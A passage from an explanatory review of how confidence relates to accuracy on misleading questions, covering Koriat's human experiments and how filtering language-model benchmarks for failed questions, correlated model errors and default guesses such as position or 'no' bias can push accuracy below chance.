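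"Weakly misleading" describes the pool of considerations, and 71% of people would still get such a question wrong. The considerations often conflict, which leaves people unsure, but they lean toward the wrong answer. If a test had as many questions leaning slightly toward the right answer as toward the wrong one, accuracy in its coin-flip bin would be near 50%.

The model doesn't specify what confidence a person will report for a 4–3 split. If people report 60% or 65%, the dip will appear in those bins. Students reported about 70% confidence on average for Koriat's misleading items. His measure of agreement would give only 0.56 for a weakly misleading pool, so it can't be read as a confidence rating.

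Koriat's papers give little direct evidence about the coin-flip bin. The 2012 paper plots accuracy at exactly 50% confidence for 36 general knowledge questions and 36 line comparisons but doesn't print the numbers. The 2018 paper's lowest bin runs from 50% to 60%, again without printed numbers. Its overall results suggest that accuracy in this bin was close to chance. Accuracy on all 124 items was 49.8%, and it must have changed little with confidence, because confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516).

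In an experiment that Koriat published in 1975, people matched pairs of foreign words with opposite meanings, such as "tuun" and "luk", to their English translations, "deep" and "shallow". They were right on 53.6% of the answers they rated as totally wild guesses and on 65.9% of those they gave the highest confidence rating. The test was not designed to mislead them, so these results don't show how they would do on one that was.

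In the 2008 experiment, the students answered every question twice. Their mean confidence in their first answers was 56.4% for those they later changed and 72.5% for those they repeated. When a student changed an answer, half of the other students, on average, had given the original one. This fits the U-shape, since people were least sure where others disagreed, but the paper doesn't report how many of the changed answers were right.

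None of these figures shows people scoring below chance on questions they rate as coin flips. Gigerenzer and colleagues' 1991 quiz comes closer: people got an estimated 47% or 48% of answers right when their confidence was between 50% and 80%. Too many weakly misleading questions would produce that result, but the response error described earlier could also have moved some mistakes into lower confidence bins.

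### Can people spot a misleading question?

If people could tell which questions were misleading, they could switch to the other answer. In *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items*, Koriat (2017) tested whether people can tell. He warned students that most people answer certain questions wrong and asked them to identify those questions. He ran five experiments, all with small groups.

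| Task | Students | Misleading items flagged | Ordinary items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and shapes, general warning | 20 | 53% | 51% |
| Lines and shapes, told that half mislead | 18 | 51% | 49% |
| Geography questions | 50 | 46% | 47% |
| Geography questions, right answer shown | 23 | 61% | 42% |
| Trick problems and ordinary math problems | 22 | 45% | 20% |

In the first three experiments, students were no better than chance at finding the misleading items. In the second, they also gave their own answers after the warning, and were right on only 29% of the misleading items. Their confidence was about 2 points lower on those items than on ordinary ones, so they may have faintly sensed that something was wrong, but not enough to help them.

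Seeing the right answer made a large difference. Koriat suggests that students then compared it with the answer they would have given, and assumed that others would make the same mistakes. This also explains how quiz writers can pick misleading questions without being any better at spotting them, since they already know the answers.

The trick problems were different because students could catch their mistakes by thinking. In one, a frog in a 30-meter well climbs two meters each day and slides back one meter each night. The frog gets out on day 29, before it can slide back, but the tempting answer is 30 days. Students flagged these problems more than twice as often as ordinary ones. But the students may have just found these problems harder, even though Koriat had told them to ignore difficulty, and he calls the comparison only suggestive.

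On the geography questions, by contrast, the same kind of thinking produces both right and wrong answers. The thought that Lima is on the Pacific coast has no feature that distinguishes it from a thought that would have led to the right city.

### Rethinking and discussion can make errors worse

More thought doesn't necessarily help with such questions. In *The Relationship between Consistency and Consensuality in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Bajšanski and Žauhar (2019) gave 70 Croatian students 24 logic problems. The students had to decide whether a conclusion followed from two premises, first quickly and then again with no time limit.

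After the students rethought their answers, their accuracy rose from 72% to 76% on problems that people usually get right but fell from 32% to 20% on problems that people usually get wrong. On these misleading problems, they changed 55% of their right first answers but only 8% of their wrong ones.

If students had drawn a fresh sample of the same size for their second answer, accuracy should have stayed about the same. The self-consistency model can explain the fall if they drew more considerations the second time. When 40% of the pool favors the right answer, 29% of people who draw seven considerations answer correctly, compared with 21% of those who draw fifteen. A larger sample is more likely to have the same majority as the pool, which lowers accuracy when most of the pool favors the wrong answer.

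Discussion has a similar effect. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) compared the decisions of individuals and pairs on general knowledge and perceptual questions. Talking to a partner made people more accurate on questions that most people got right and less accurate on those that most people got wrong. It also made them more confident in their wrong answers.

One reason may be that pairs tend to follow their more confident member. Suppose two people separately sample seven considerations from the same pool, then adopt the answer of whoever has the more lopsided split, choosing at random if the splits are equal. Pairing raises accuracy from 71% to 77% if 60% of the pool favors the right answer, but lowers it from 29% to 23% if only 40% does. A group's wrong answers may therefore no longer fall in the low-confidence bins at all.

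### Does representative sampling flatter people?

Koriat also uses these results to criticize representative sampling, the method that Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend, as a way to test how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. He argues that people have adapted to their surroundings through learning and evolution, so the majority is usually right on questions drawn from those surroundings. Someone whose confidence merely follows the majority will therefore seem able to detect their own errors.

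For example, students got almost 80% of random questions comparing the populations or areas of European countries right, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.674. On the 2018 test, where half the items were misleading, the AUROC was 0.516, close to chance. When Koriat counted the majority's answer as correct, the AUROC was 0.666 on the random questions and 0.591 on the 2018 test. Confidence still followed the majority on the 2018 test, but it barely tracked accuracy because the majority was so often wrong.

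A defender of representative sampling can reply that tests full of misleading questions don't resemble the situations in which people use their judgment. Koriat largely agrees. He thinks relying on agreement among considerations is a quick and useful shortcut, and that its success in ordinary surroundings supports the ecological view that people's judgment is adapted to their environment. In his view, representative samples are the right way to measure how well people judge their knowledge in everyday life, but finding out how they make those judgments requires deliberately unusual samples.

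Two sets of results can therefore both be correct. People may be well calibrated on random questions about cities and still have no general ability to recognize when they are wrong, so their calibration may not hold when the mix of questions changes.

The items that most people got right in Koriat's 2018 study were not a representative sample, though he treats them as one. People's mean confidence on these items was only 1.5 points above their accuracy, and he presents this as support for the claim that representative sampling removes overconfidence. But he had sorted the items by their results and chosen them to match the misleading ones, which left out many of the easiest. A random sample would include those easy items and some misleading ones. In three experiments on predicting other people's preferences, beliefs and attitudes, he did not seek out misleading items, and most people were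 still wrong on 10 of 60, 4 of 60 and 4 of 50.

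## What happens when a test keeps the questions that models get wrong?

Koriat identified misleading items by checking which ones most people had answered wrongly. Builders of language-model tests often select questions in a similar way. They collect candidate questions, run one or more models on them, and drop the ones the models get right, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. This filter can push accuracy below one half on questions a model rates as coin flips, even if the model's confidence was perfectly calibrated on the candidates.

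### How a filter changes each confidence bin

Suppose a model is calibrated on a large pool of two-choice questions and always gives the same answer to the same question. The test's builders keep every question it got wrong and half of those it got right. Of 100 answers at 50% confidence, 50 wrong ones and 25 right ones remain, so the model's accuracy on the questions it rated as coin flips is 33%. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 20 wrong ones and 40 right ones remain, so accuracy is 67%.

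At confidence c, the odds of a right answer in the original pool are c / (1 − c). If a wrongly answered question is r times as likely to stay in the test as a rightly answered one, then

odds after filtering = [c / (1 − c)] / r.

| Confidence (= accuracy before filtering) | Accuracy, r = 1.5 | Accuracy, r = 2 | Accuracy, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 43% | 27% |
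| 70% | 61% | 54% | 37% |
| 80% | 73% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 69% |
| 95% | 93% | 90% | 83% |

The coin-flip bin starts at one half, so any r above 1 takes its accuracy below that. Other bins fall below one half only if their confidence is less than r / (1 + r), which is 67% when r is 2 and 80% when r is 4.

The column for r = 1.5 closely matches the imaginary model from the start, which was right 40%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 85% of the time in the bins from 50% to 90%. A calibrated model could therefore produce nearly the same numbers on a mildly filtered test, except in the top bin, where the imaginary model got one in ten wrong. A calibrated model makes no mistakes at 100% confidence, so filtering can't lower its accuracy there.

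### New answers to the same questions

Test builders often filter questions using one set of answers and then publish scores from a new run. If a model's answers vary between runs, some of its wrong answers in the filtering run were due to chance, and it may get those questions right in the new run.

Let x be a model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and suppose x follows a Beta(2,2) distribution across the questions in its coin-flip bin. This distribution is a symmetric hump with a mean of 50%, and about four fifths of the questions have an x between 20% and 80%. If the builders run the model once and keep the questions it fails, each question stays with probability 1 − x, so harder questions are more likely to stay. By Bayes' theorem, the kept questions follow a Beta(2,3) distribution, and each further failure required adds 1 to the second number. The mean of Beta(a,b) is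 a / (a + b), so the model's expected accuracy on a new run is 2/5, or 40%, on questions it failed once, and 2/7, or 29%, on questions it failed in all three runs.

For any distribution with mean m and variance v,

accuracy on a new run after one failure = m − v / (1 − m).

Here v is the variance between questions from Miller's formula.

| Chances of success in the coin-flip bin | Variance | New run, failed once | New run, failed three times |
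|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.05 | 40% | 29% |
| Evenly spread from 0% to 100% | 0.083 | 33% | 20% |
| Half at 0%, half at 100% | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

The filter's effect depends on whether an unsure model guesses afresh each time or repeats its earlier choice. A model that always repeats its answers will get every remaining question wrong, but if every question is a coin flip for the model, the filter doesn't change its expected score on a new run, however many failures the builders require.

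Filtering can push a score below chance when the score reuses the answers that were used to choose the questions. Suppose three people guess on four-option questions, and the test keeps only the questions that at least two of them got wrong. Their original guesses are right only 17% of the time on those questions, although they would be right 25% of the time if they guessed again. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, similarly keeps questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. If the non-experts' score on the set comes from the answers used to select it, a result below 25% wouldn't show that they do worse than guessing.

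Choosing questions that people get wrong lowers a model's score only to the extent that the same questions are hard for the model. The best accuracy on GPQA was 38.8% when the test came out in 2023 and 79.7% by February 2025, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (June 2026) examined 130 GPQA Diamond questions that 52 models had all answered and found none that every model got wrong.

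### Mild filters and strict ones

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, used a mild filter. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and continued with a question only if at least one answer was wrong. If the four answers came from separate runs of one model with the Beta(2,2) spread, this rule would lower its accuracy on a new run only from 50% to 46%. Requiring all four to be wrong would lower it to 25%.

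*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a much stricter filter (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organizers tested each submitted question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more models if it had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if no more than one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, which experts then reviewed.

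At launch in early 2025, accuracy ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". They attribute the few right answers to models' inconsistency between runs, since a model that missed a question by bad luck during selection may get it right on a new run.

Most of the questions need a short written answer, so the overall score has no useful chance level. But 24% are multiple-choice, with five or more options. GPT-4o got at most 11% of these right, even if all its correct answers were multiple-choice. That is below chance unless the questions typically had nine or more options. The same calculation gives a maximum of 12.5% for Grok 2, which was not used to filter the questions. These figures cover answers at every level of confidence, not just those the models rated as coin flips.

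### Can a filter explain a calibration error of 80 points?

The eight launch models also had root mean square (RMS) calibration errors between 73 and 89 points on Humanity's Last Exam. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight. Phan and colleagues interpret these errors as a failure to recognize questions beyond the models' abilities.

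A strict filter could have produced much of this gap by itself. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 81% confidence on all 70,000 attempts. It gets about 13,300 wrong. If the filter keeps exactly those, the model has 81% confidence and zero accuracy on the remaining attempts, so its calibration error is 81 points.

This is the most extreme case. The real filter also required other models to fail, so it couldn't have kept exactly the questions that one model got wrong. GPT-4o's error of 89 points is even larger. But the contributors were already trying to write questions that models would fail, so a model that was calibrated on everyday questions could have been overconfident on their submissions even before the filter. The scoring may also have raised the numbers, because the grading model was told to record 100% confidence when an answer didn't give a confidence level.

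The models tested at launch are old, and newer models' scores are a better guide to what the test measures today. In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* still reported calibration errors above 70% for most models on the test.

### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered questions

*TruthfulQA* offers a more direct comparison because only some of its questions were filtered. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. They tried the first batch on GPT-3 175B, the largest GPT-3 model, and removed questions that it answered correctly every time, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model.

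The tables in TruthfulQA give the average truth score for all 817 questions and for the unfiltered ones, so readers can calculate the score for the filtered ones.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (the filter model) | 14% | 28% | 14 points |
| GPT-3 175B with a "helpful" prompt | 58% | 60% | 2 points |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 22% | 26% | 4 points |
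| GPT-J 6B | 24% | 29% | 5 points |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29% | 30% | 1 point |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 40% | 38% | −2 points |

The filter model scored half as well on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones, a gap of 14 points. The gap for the other models was 5 points or less. The filtered questions may be somewhat harder for all the models, but that would explain only a small part of the filter model's gap.

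The gap also nearly disappeared when a prompt encouraged the same model, GPT-3 175B, to answer truthfully. That prompt made noncommittal replies such as "I have no comment" more common, and these count as true. Even so, the result suggests that the filter selected mistakes specific to that model under one prompt, not only questions the model could never answer.

The filter can't explain TruthfulQA's best-known result, that larger models did worse. On the unfiltered questions alone, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters scored 28%, while the one with 350 million scored 38%. In a multiple-choice version of the test, most models scored below chance and larger ones again did worse. Lin and colleagues think this happens because larger models are better at imitating the misconceptions. As evidence, they report that larger models did better when one to three words in each question were changed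 to turn it into ordinary trivia.

All these scores date from 2021. Lin and colleagues later added newer models, including WebGPT, which could search the web. The newer models did better, and accuracy rose with size again among the largest models, but the best was still far below the human score of 94%.

### The same questions in another format

A filter's effect can fade when the test's format changes. SimpleQA's writers selected questions that models got wrong when answering without options. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) added three wrong options to each question, so models had to choose among four.

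| Model | Accuracy, no options | Accuracy, four options | Calibration error, no options | Calibration error, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 45 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 65% | 61 points | 17 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 47% | 75 points | 32 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 44% | 81 points | 36 points |

Every model scored well above the 25% chance level. A model that can't recall an answer doesn't necessarily prefer a wrong option to the right one. The wrong options may also have been easy to rule out, because GPT-4o mini wrote them. In the new format, GPT-4o's calibration error almost vanished, but the smaller models remained badly overconfident.

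Wei and colleagues also measured confidence on SimpleQA by asking each model the same question 100 times and taking the share of runs that gave its most common answer. For o1-preview, this share roughly matched accuracy, even though the questions had no answer options. When the model had to state its confidence as a number, the number was too high. Both measures used the same filtered questions, so the filter can't be the only reason for the overconfidence in the stated numbers.

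Scores on SimpleQA have risen since 2024, when GPT-4o answered 38% of questions correctly and o1-preview 43%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up the labels and cut the test to 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on that version at the time, 55.6, on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those a model attempts.

### A filter that left a model below chance

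The clearest measured case of a filter pushing a model below chance comes from an exam for Ukrainian judges. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on 11,990 four-option questions from the official question bank, showing them only the options, to find and remove questions that a model could answer just by picking the option that sounded most like real law.

Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options eight times, in random orders, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times. Pure guessing would get that many right only 2.7% of the time. This removed about a third of the questions and left 8,128.

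Before the filter, Haiku picked the right option 38.3% of the time. On the remaining questions it scored 20.4%, with a 95% interval from 19.5% to 21.3%, so the shortfall from the 25% expected from random guessing is far too large to be random variation. Haiku also favored certain answer positions, but given where the right answers were, that alone would have lowered its score only to 24.7%.

The filter had a lasting effect because Haiku's choices were not random. In eight attempts at each question, Haiku never found the right answer on 29% of the questions and always found it on 12%. A model that guessed at random each time would be expected to get about 0.2 questions out of 11,990 right all eight times, but Haiku got 1,419. The variance between questions was therefore large, which is when a filter lowers scores on a new run.

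With the question hidden, a model has little evidence for any answer, so these answers resemble the uncertain ones in a coin-flip bin. But Ovcharov didn't ask Haiku for its confidence, which may have been high for some of its choices.

### Why other models' scores fall too

A filter built with one model lowers another model's score if the two tend to fail on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average; random wrong picks would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set, tested with 349 models and made up mostly of ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

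Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that the mistakes of 130 models became more alike as the models became more capable. Filtering questions with the best models of the time is therefore likely to lower other leading models' scores substantially.

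On a two-choice question there is only one wrong option, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The useful measure is how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this through the models' error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

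If both models are right half the time, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. Dividing by 0.5 gives the second model's error rate on the questions that the first got wrong, so its accuracy there is 0.5 − ρ/2.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs from a group of 15 open models on true-or-false claims. For false claims, the correlation between errors in the models' written verdicts was about 0.25. With that correlation, keeping only the questions the first model gets wrong would lower the second model's accuracy from 50% to 37.5%. In the earlier example, where a model fails a question once and then tries again, the correlation is 0.2 and accuracy is 40%, so filtering with another model can lower accuracy as much as filtering with the model itself.

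Using models from different families only partly solves the problem. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their text, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the two-choice example, these correlations give accuracies of 32% and 37%.

The filter's effect on the coin-flip bin depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate among answers that the second model rates at about 50%. If the second model guesses at random on those questions, its errors there can't correlate with another model's, and the filter leaves its accuracy in that bin at one half. Gorbett and colleagues' figures cover all answers to false claims, so the correlation among uncertain answers could be higher or lower.

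*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro test, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. If each model had independently missed a random 60% of the questions, the expected number missed by all 37 would have been far below one. On one of the 160, every model chose the same one of the nine wrong options.

### How far the damage spreads in real tests

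On the Ukrainian exam, Haiku's filter also made the test harder for other models, but it left some of them only slightly below chance. Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the first option 92% of the time, nine of the other models scored between 22.5% and 25.7% on the questions the filter kept. They scored between 52% and 67% on the questions it removed, so they tended to get the same questions right as Haiku. Although none of the nine took part in the selection, three scored at least a full point below what their position habits would have earned.

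Two stronger models kept most of their advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right option 32% of the time on the kept questions, and GPT-5.6 51.5% of the time. GPT-5.6 had agreed with Haiku's choices less often than any of the nine models. Ovcharov concludes that filtering against one model doesn't protect a test against a better one.

When several models vote on which questions to keep, each has less influence. Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the answers it voted with. The vote matters only when the other models' votes don't settle whether a question stays. In those cases, the question stays in the test only if the model answers it wrong.

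Li measured how much voting on a panel lowers a model's score by forming random panels from stored results. Voting on a panel of eight lowered a model's score by 4.1 points on a coding test and 6.5 points on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test. The loss shrank to 0.4 points with 96 models on the coding test and to 1.0 point with 64 models on MMLU. On the coding test, it also fell to about a third when Li scored a model on its answers to a differently worded prompt, which were not used in the vote. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, the family's other models lost less, 0.7 points on average.

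MMLU-Pro itself began with a vote of this kind. Its builders removed MMLU questions that at least five of eight models got right, then reviewed the rest. Li looked at 31 systems unrelated to those eight, all of which scored below 40% on the original questions. They scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the questions that remained. The filter and the review brought weak models down to the 25% chance level, but not clearly below it.

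### Filters also keep faulty questions

Filtering for errors also collects questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a model gets 80% of the other 970 right. If the builders keep only the questions the model appears to fail, they keep 194 sound questions along with the 30 faulty ones, and the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%.

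If a model is purely guessing between two options, a wrong answer key doesn't change its average score. But if the model knows enough to be right 60% of the time, a wrong key lowers its average score to 40%. Wrong keys can therefore lower accuracy in the coin-flip bin when response error has mixed some better-informed answers into it, and they lower accuracy more in the high-confidence bins.

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have errors. For the public version of Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They warn that not every disagreement is a mistake in the answer key, because a single reviewer can miss a decisive fact. *HLE-Verified*, a corrected version of the exam from February 2026, reports that flaws in the original distorted models' measured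 accuracy and calibration.

### Why build tests this way?

Test builders have good reasons to look for failures. By the time Humanity's Last Exam came out, leading models answered more than 90% of MMLU questions correctly, so most of those questions no longer helped to compare them. Rare but serious errors are also easier to study when a test includes many questions that cause them. Lin and colleagues say that TruthfulQA looks for a weakness "rather than testing models on a useful task". They add that its questions don't come from a system in everyday use, so the scores may overestimate or underestimate how truthful a model would be in such a system.

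Wei and colleagues checked whether SimpleQA was hard only for the models its writers had used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different company, got 29% of the questions right, compared with GPT-4o's 38%, so they judged the test to be hard for leading models in general. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, and it got 44.5% of those it attempted right, more than GPT-4o's 38%. This supports the claim that the questions are hard, but it doesn't rule out an extra penalty for GPT-4o.

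Filtering a test can change models' scores but leave their rankings mostly the same. Among 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the MMLU questions kept for MMLU-Pro, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order between the full set and the kept set. Li found that random subsets of the same size would produce between 1 and 8 such changes. Rankings were much less stable among systems near chance. Models used in the filter should also be considered separately, since *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs that such tests lower the filter model's scores more than those of other models.

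Judging confidence on these tests is harder to defend. Phan and colleagues argue that a model should lower its confidence on questions beyond its ability. That is fair when the difficulty is apparent from the question, as with one about an obscure bone in a hummingbird's tail. But the filter also depends on whether the model's answer was right, which is information the model doesn't have. Among questions the model rates as equally hard, the filter keeps the ones the model got wrong. A model that lowered its confidence enough to match its accuracy on the filtered test would be underconfident on the original pool. In the example with r = 2, it would have to state 67% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time on unfiltered questions.

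Researchers can make this adjustment by recalibrating a model's confidence on questions from the filtered test. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recalibrated models on 1,000 questions from a four-option version of SimpleQA, then tested them on another 1,000. They used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A larger constant makes the probabilities more equal but never changes which option is favored. With two options, the favored one therefore stays at 50% or above, so temperature scaling can't correct the model's confidence on coin-flip questions if filtering has lowered its accuracy on them to 40%.

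## Which cues and default guesses mislead an unsure model?

Filtering a test lowers an unsure model's score on a new run only when the model's choices follow a pattern. If the model picked at random, its score would stay at one half. The pattern may come from a default guess, such as answering "no" or picking the first option regardless of the question, or from a cue in the content, such as a famous name. Either can also push the score in a coin-flip bin below one half on an unfiltered test, if it leads to the wrong answer on most of the questions in the bin.

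### When a default guess lowers accuracy

Suppose a model answers "no" to a share h of the yes/no questions it is unsure about, and "no" is right for a share k of them. If its guesses are otherwise unrelated to the truth,

accuracy = hk + (1 − h)(1 − k).

A model that says "no" 80% of the time, when "no" is right 35% of the time, gets 28% of the questions right by saying "no" and 13% by saying "yes", or 41% in all. In general, accuracy is 0.5 + 2(h − 0.5)(k − 0.5), where h is the share of questions the model answers "no" and k is the share for which "no" is right. If the answer key is balanced, accuracy is 50% however often the model says "no". Accuracy falls below 50% only when the model favors one answer and the other is right more often.

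A default guess can't push accuracy below the share of questions that have the rarer answer. GPT-3.5 got 35% of Sun and colleagues' yes/no questions right, so a default guess alone could explain that score only if at least 65% of the questions had the same correct answer.

A model that defaults to one answer when unsure can expect to score 50% on those questions only if their correct answers are evenly split, and a balanced test doesn't guarantee that. If a test has 500 true claims and 500 false ones, and the model confidently recognizes 200 of the true claims and 350 of the false ones, it has to guess on the remaining 300 true and 150 false claims. If it says "no" to 80% of each, it gets 40% of its guesses right.

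Filtering a test down to the questions a model got wrong can also unbalance the answer key. If a model guesses afresh each time and says "no" 80% of the time, it will get about 50 wrong on a test of 100 yes/no questions with a balanced key. The right answer to about 40 of those 50 is "yes", so if the model answers them again, its expected score is 32%.

### The first marble and the first option

A preference for one position is easiest to see when the question gives little reason to choose. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models sentences about someone drawing a marble from a bag. When the bag held 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a token probability of 99.7%, although the two colors should have had almost equal probability.

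GPT-4o mini often favored the color mentioned first, and Llama 3.1 8B often favored the second. The color names also mattered. GPT-4o mini favored purple in all 100 problems when purple came before white, regardless of the numbers, but nearly always favored the more numerous color when white came first. Each color was the more numerous in half of the problems, so always picking the first color would have given the better bet exactly half the time.

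These probabilities make default guesses harder to find. If a model puts nearly all its token probability on the first option by default, its answer goes in the top confidence bin rather than the coin-flip bin.

The models in that study are now old. Kensho's follow-up, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), found different patterns in newer ones. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous color, while GPT-4.1 mini almost always favored the first color.

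On real test questions, the usual method is to move the right answer between positions and compare the scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with MMLU in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placing every right answer at A, then B, then C, then D. The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
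|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Worked examples in the prompt sometimes made the habit worse. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's gap for direct answers grew to 57 points. Models in thinking mode, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were barely affected.

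The gaps cover all answers, including those the models knew, so they probably understate the effect of position when a model is unsure. If position matters only in those cases, the gap on them is the overall gap divided by the share of questions the model is unsure about. If DeepSeek-V4 were unsure about a fifth of the questions, its 8-point overall gap would mean a 40-point gap on that fifth. Li and colleagues did not record confidence, so the true figure is unknown.

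When the correct answers are spread evenly across the options, a model's habit of favoring or avoiding certain options cancels out in its total score. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, but the correct answers were spread about evenly, and the models' ordinary scores were very close to their averages over all four positions.

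Answer keys written by language models may spread the right answers less evenly across the options. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), most of the models tested tended to put the right answer at A when they wrote mathematics questions. This skew would help a model that favors the first option and hurt one that favors the last, as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro did in *SCOPE* (2025).

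### "No" in place of "I don't know"

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) comes closest to breaking down default guesses by confidence. The study tested GPT-4o and three small open models on seven sets of questions. It sorted each model's questions by whether the model knew the answer, had it wrong, or said it didn't know. It then asked each question in two forms, one calling for "yes" or "no" and one offering a choice between two written-out statements.

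The lean toward "no" is a model's accuracy on questions where "no" was right minus its accuracy where "yes" was right. On questions the model had said it couldn't answer, the lean was stronger in the yes/no form in 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set. It was weaker on questions where the model had some belief, right or wrong.

The models seem to have given many of these "no" answers because they didn't know. Song and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to questions that Qwen2.5 7B couldn't answer and whose right answer was "yes". The model then dropped 94% of its "no" answers, but only 30% of its "yes" answers. For GPT-4o the figures were 62% and 34%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually strengthened the lean toward "no", although in English it weakened most habits of choosing an option by its position.

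Models appear to favor the word "no" itself more than the verdict it expresses. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question in English raised the number of "no"-type answers by 31% to 203%. For all but one model, "no" also became more common when the question asked whether the model disagreed, which reverses the meaning of "no".

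*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated the effects of the verdict, the word and the printed position in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models, and found that their mix differed from model to model. A researcher therefore can't assume that an unsure model leans toward "no".

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models and found that some favored "yes" while others favored "no". They asked, for instance, whether it follows that someone might be at a party if he will probably be there. They turned reasoning off where possible. Only nine models scored above 50% both when "yes" was right and when "no" was right. Qwen3-0.6B scored 55% overall, with 94% on questions where "yes" was right and under 10% where "no" was right. With the same accuracy on each kind, it would have scored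 39% if "yes" had been right for only 35% of the questions.

Accuracy averaged over all models was 29%, far below chance, on questions that began "Does it not follow that". In a related comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 18% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Its share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%.

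English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, so a model that answers "yes" may mean that the conclusion is correct. The answer key counts that answer as wrong, which can make the result look like a severe failure of logic. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the wording is ambiguous.

Some of their other questions also have a debatable key. One says that Savir might be at the party and asks, "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The key says "yes", but the fact that he might be there doesn't settle whether he probably will be. Gemma 4 31B got almost everything right when asked whether the conclusion was valid or invalid, which avoids the problem.

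### The more famous name

Models also use cues in the content of a question. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, followed models through training on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At first the models picked the name they had seen more often. Next they picked the name in a certain position, and later the right answer. But the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family, were still choosing by position at the end of the main stage of training.

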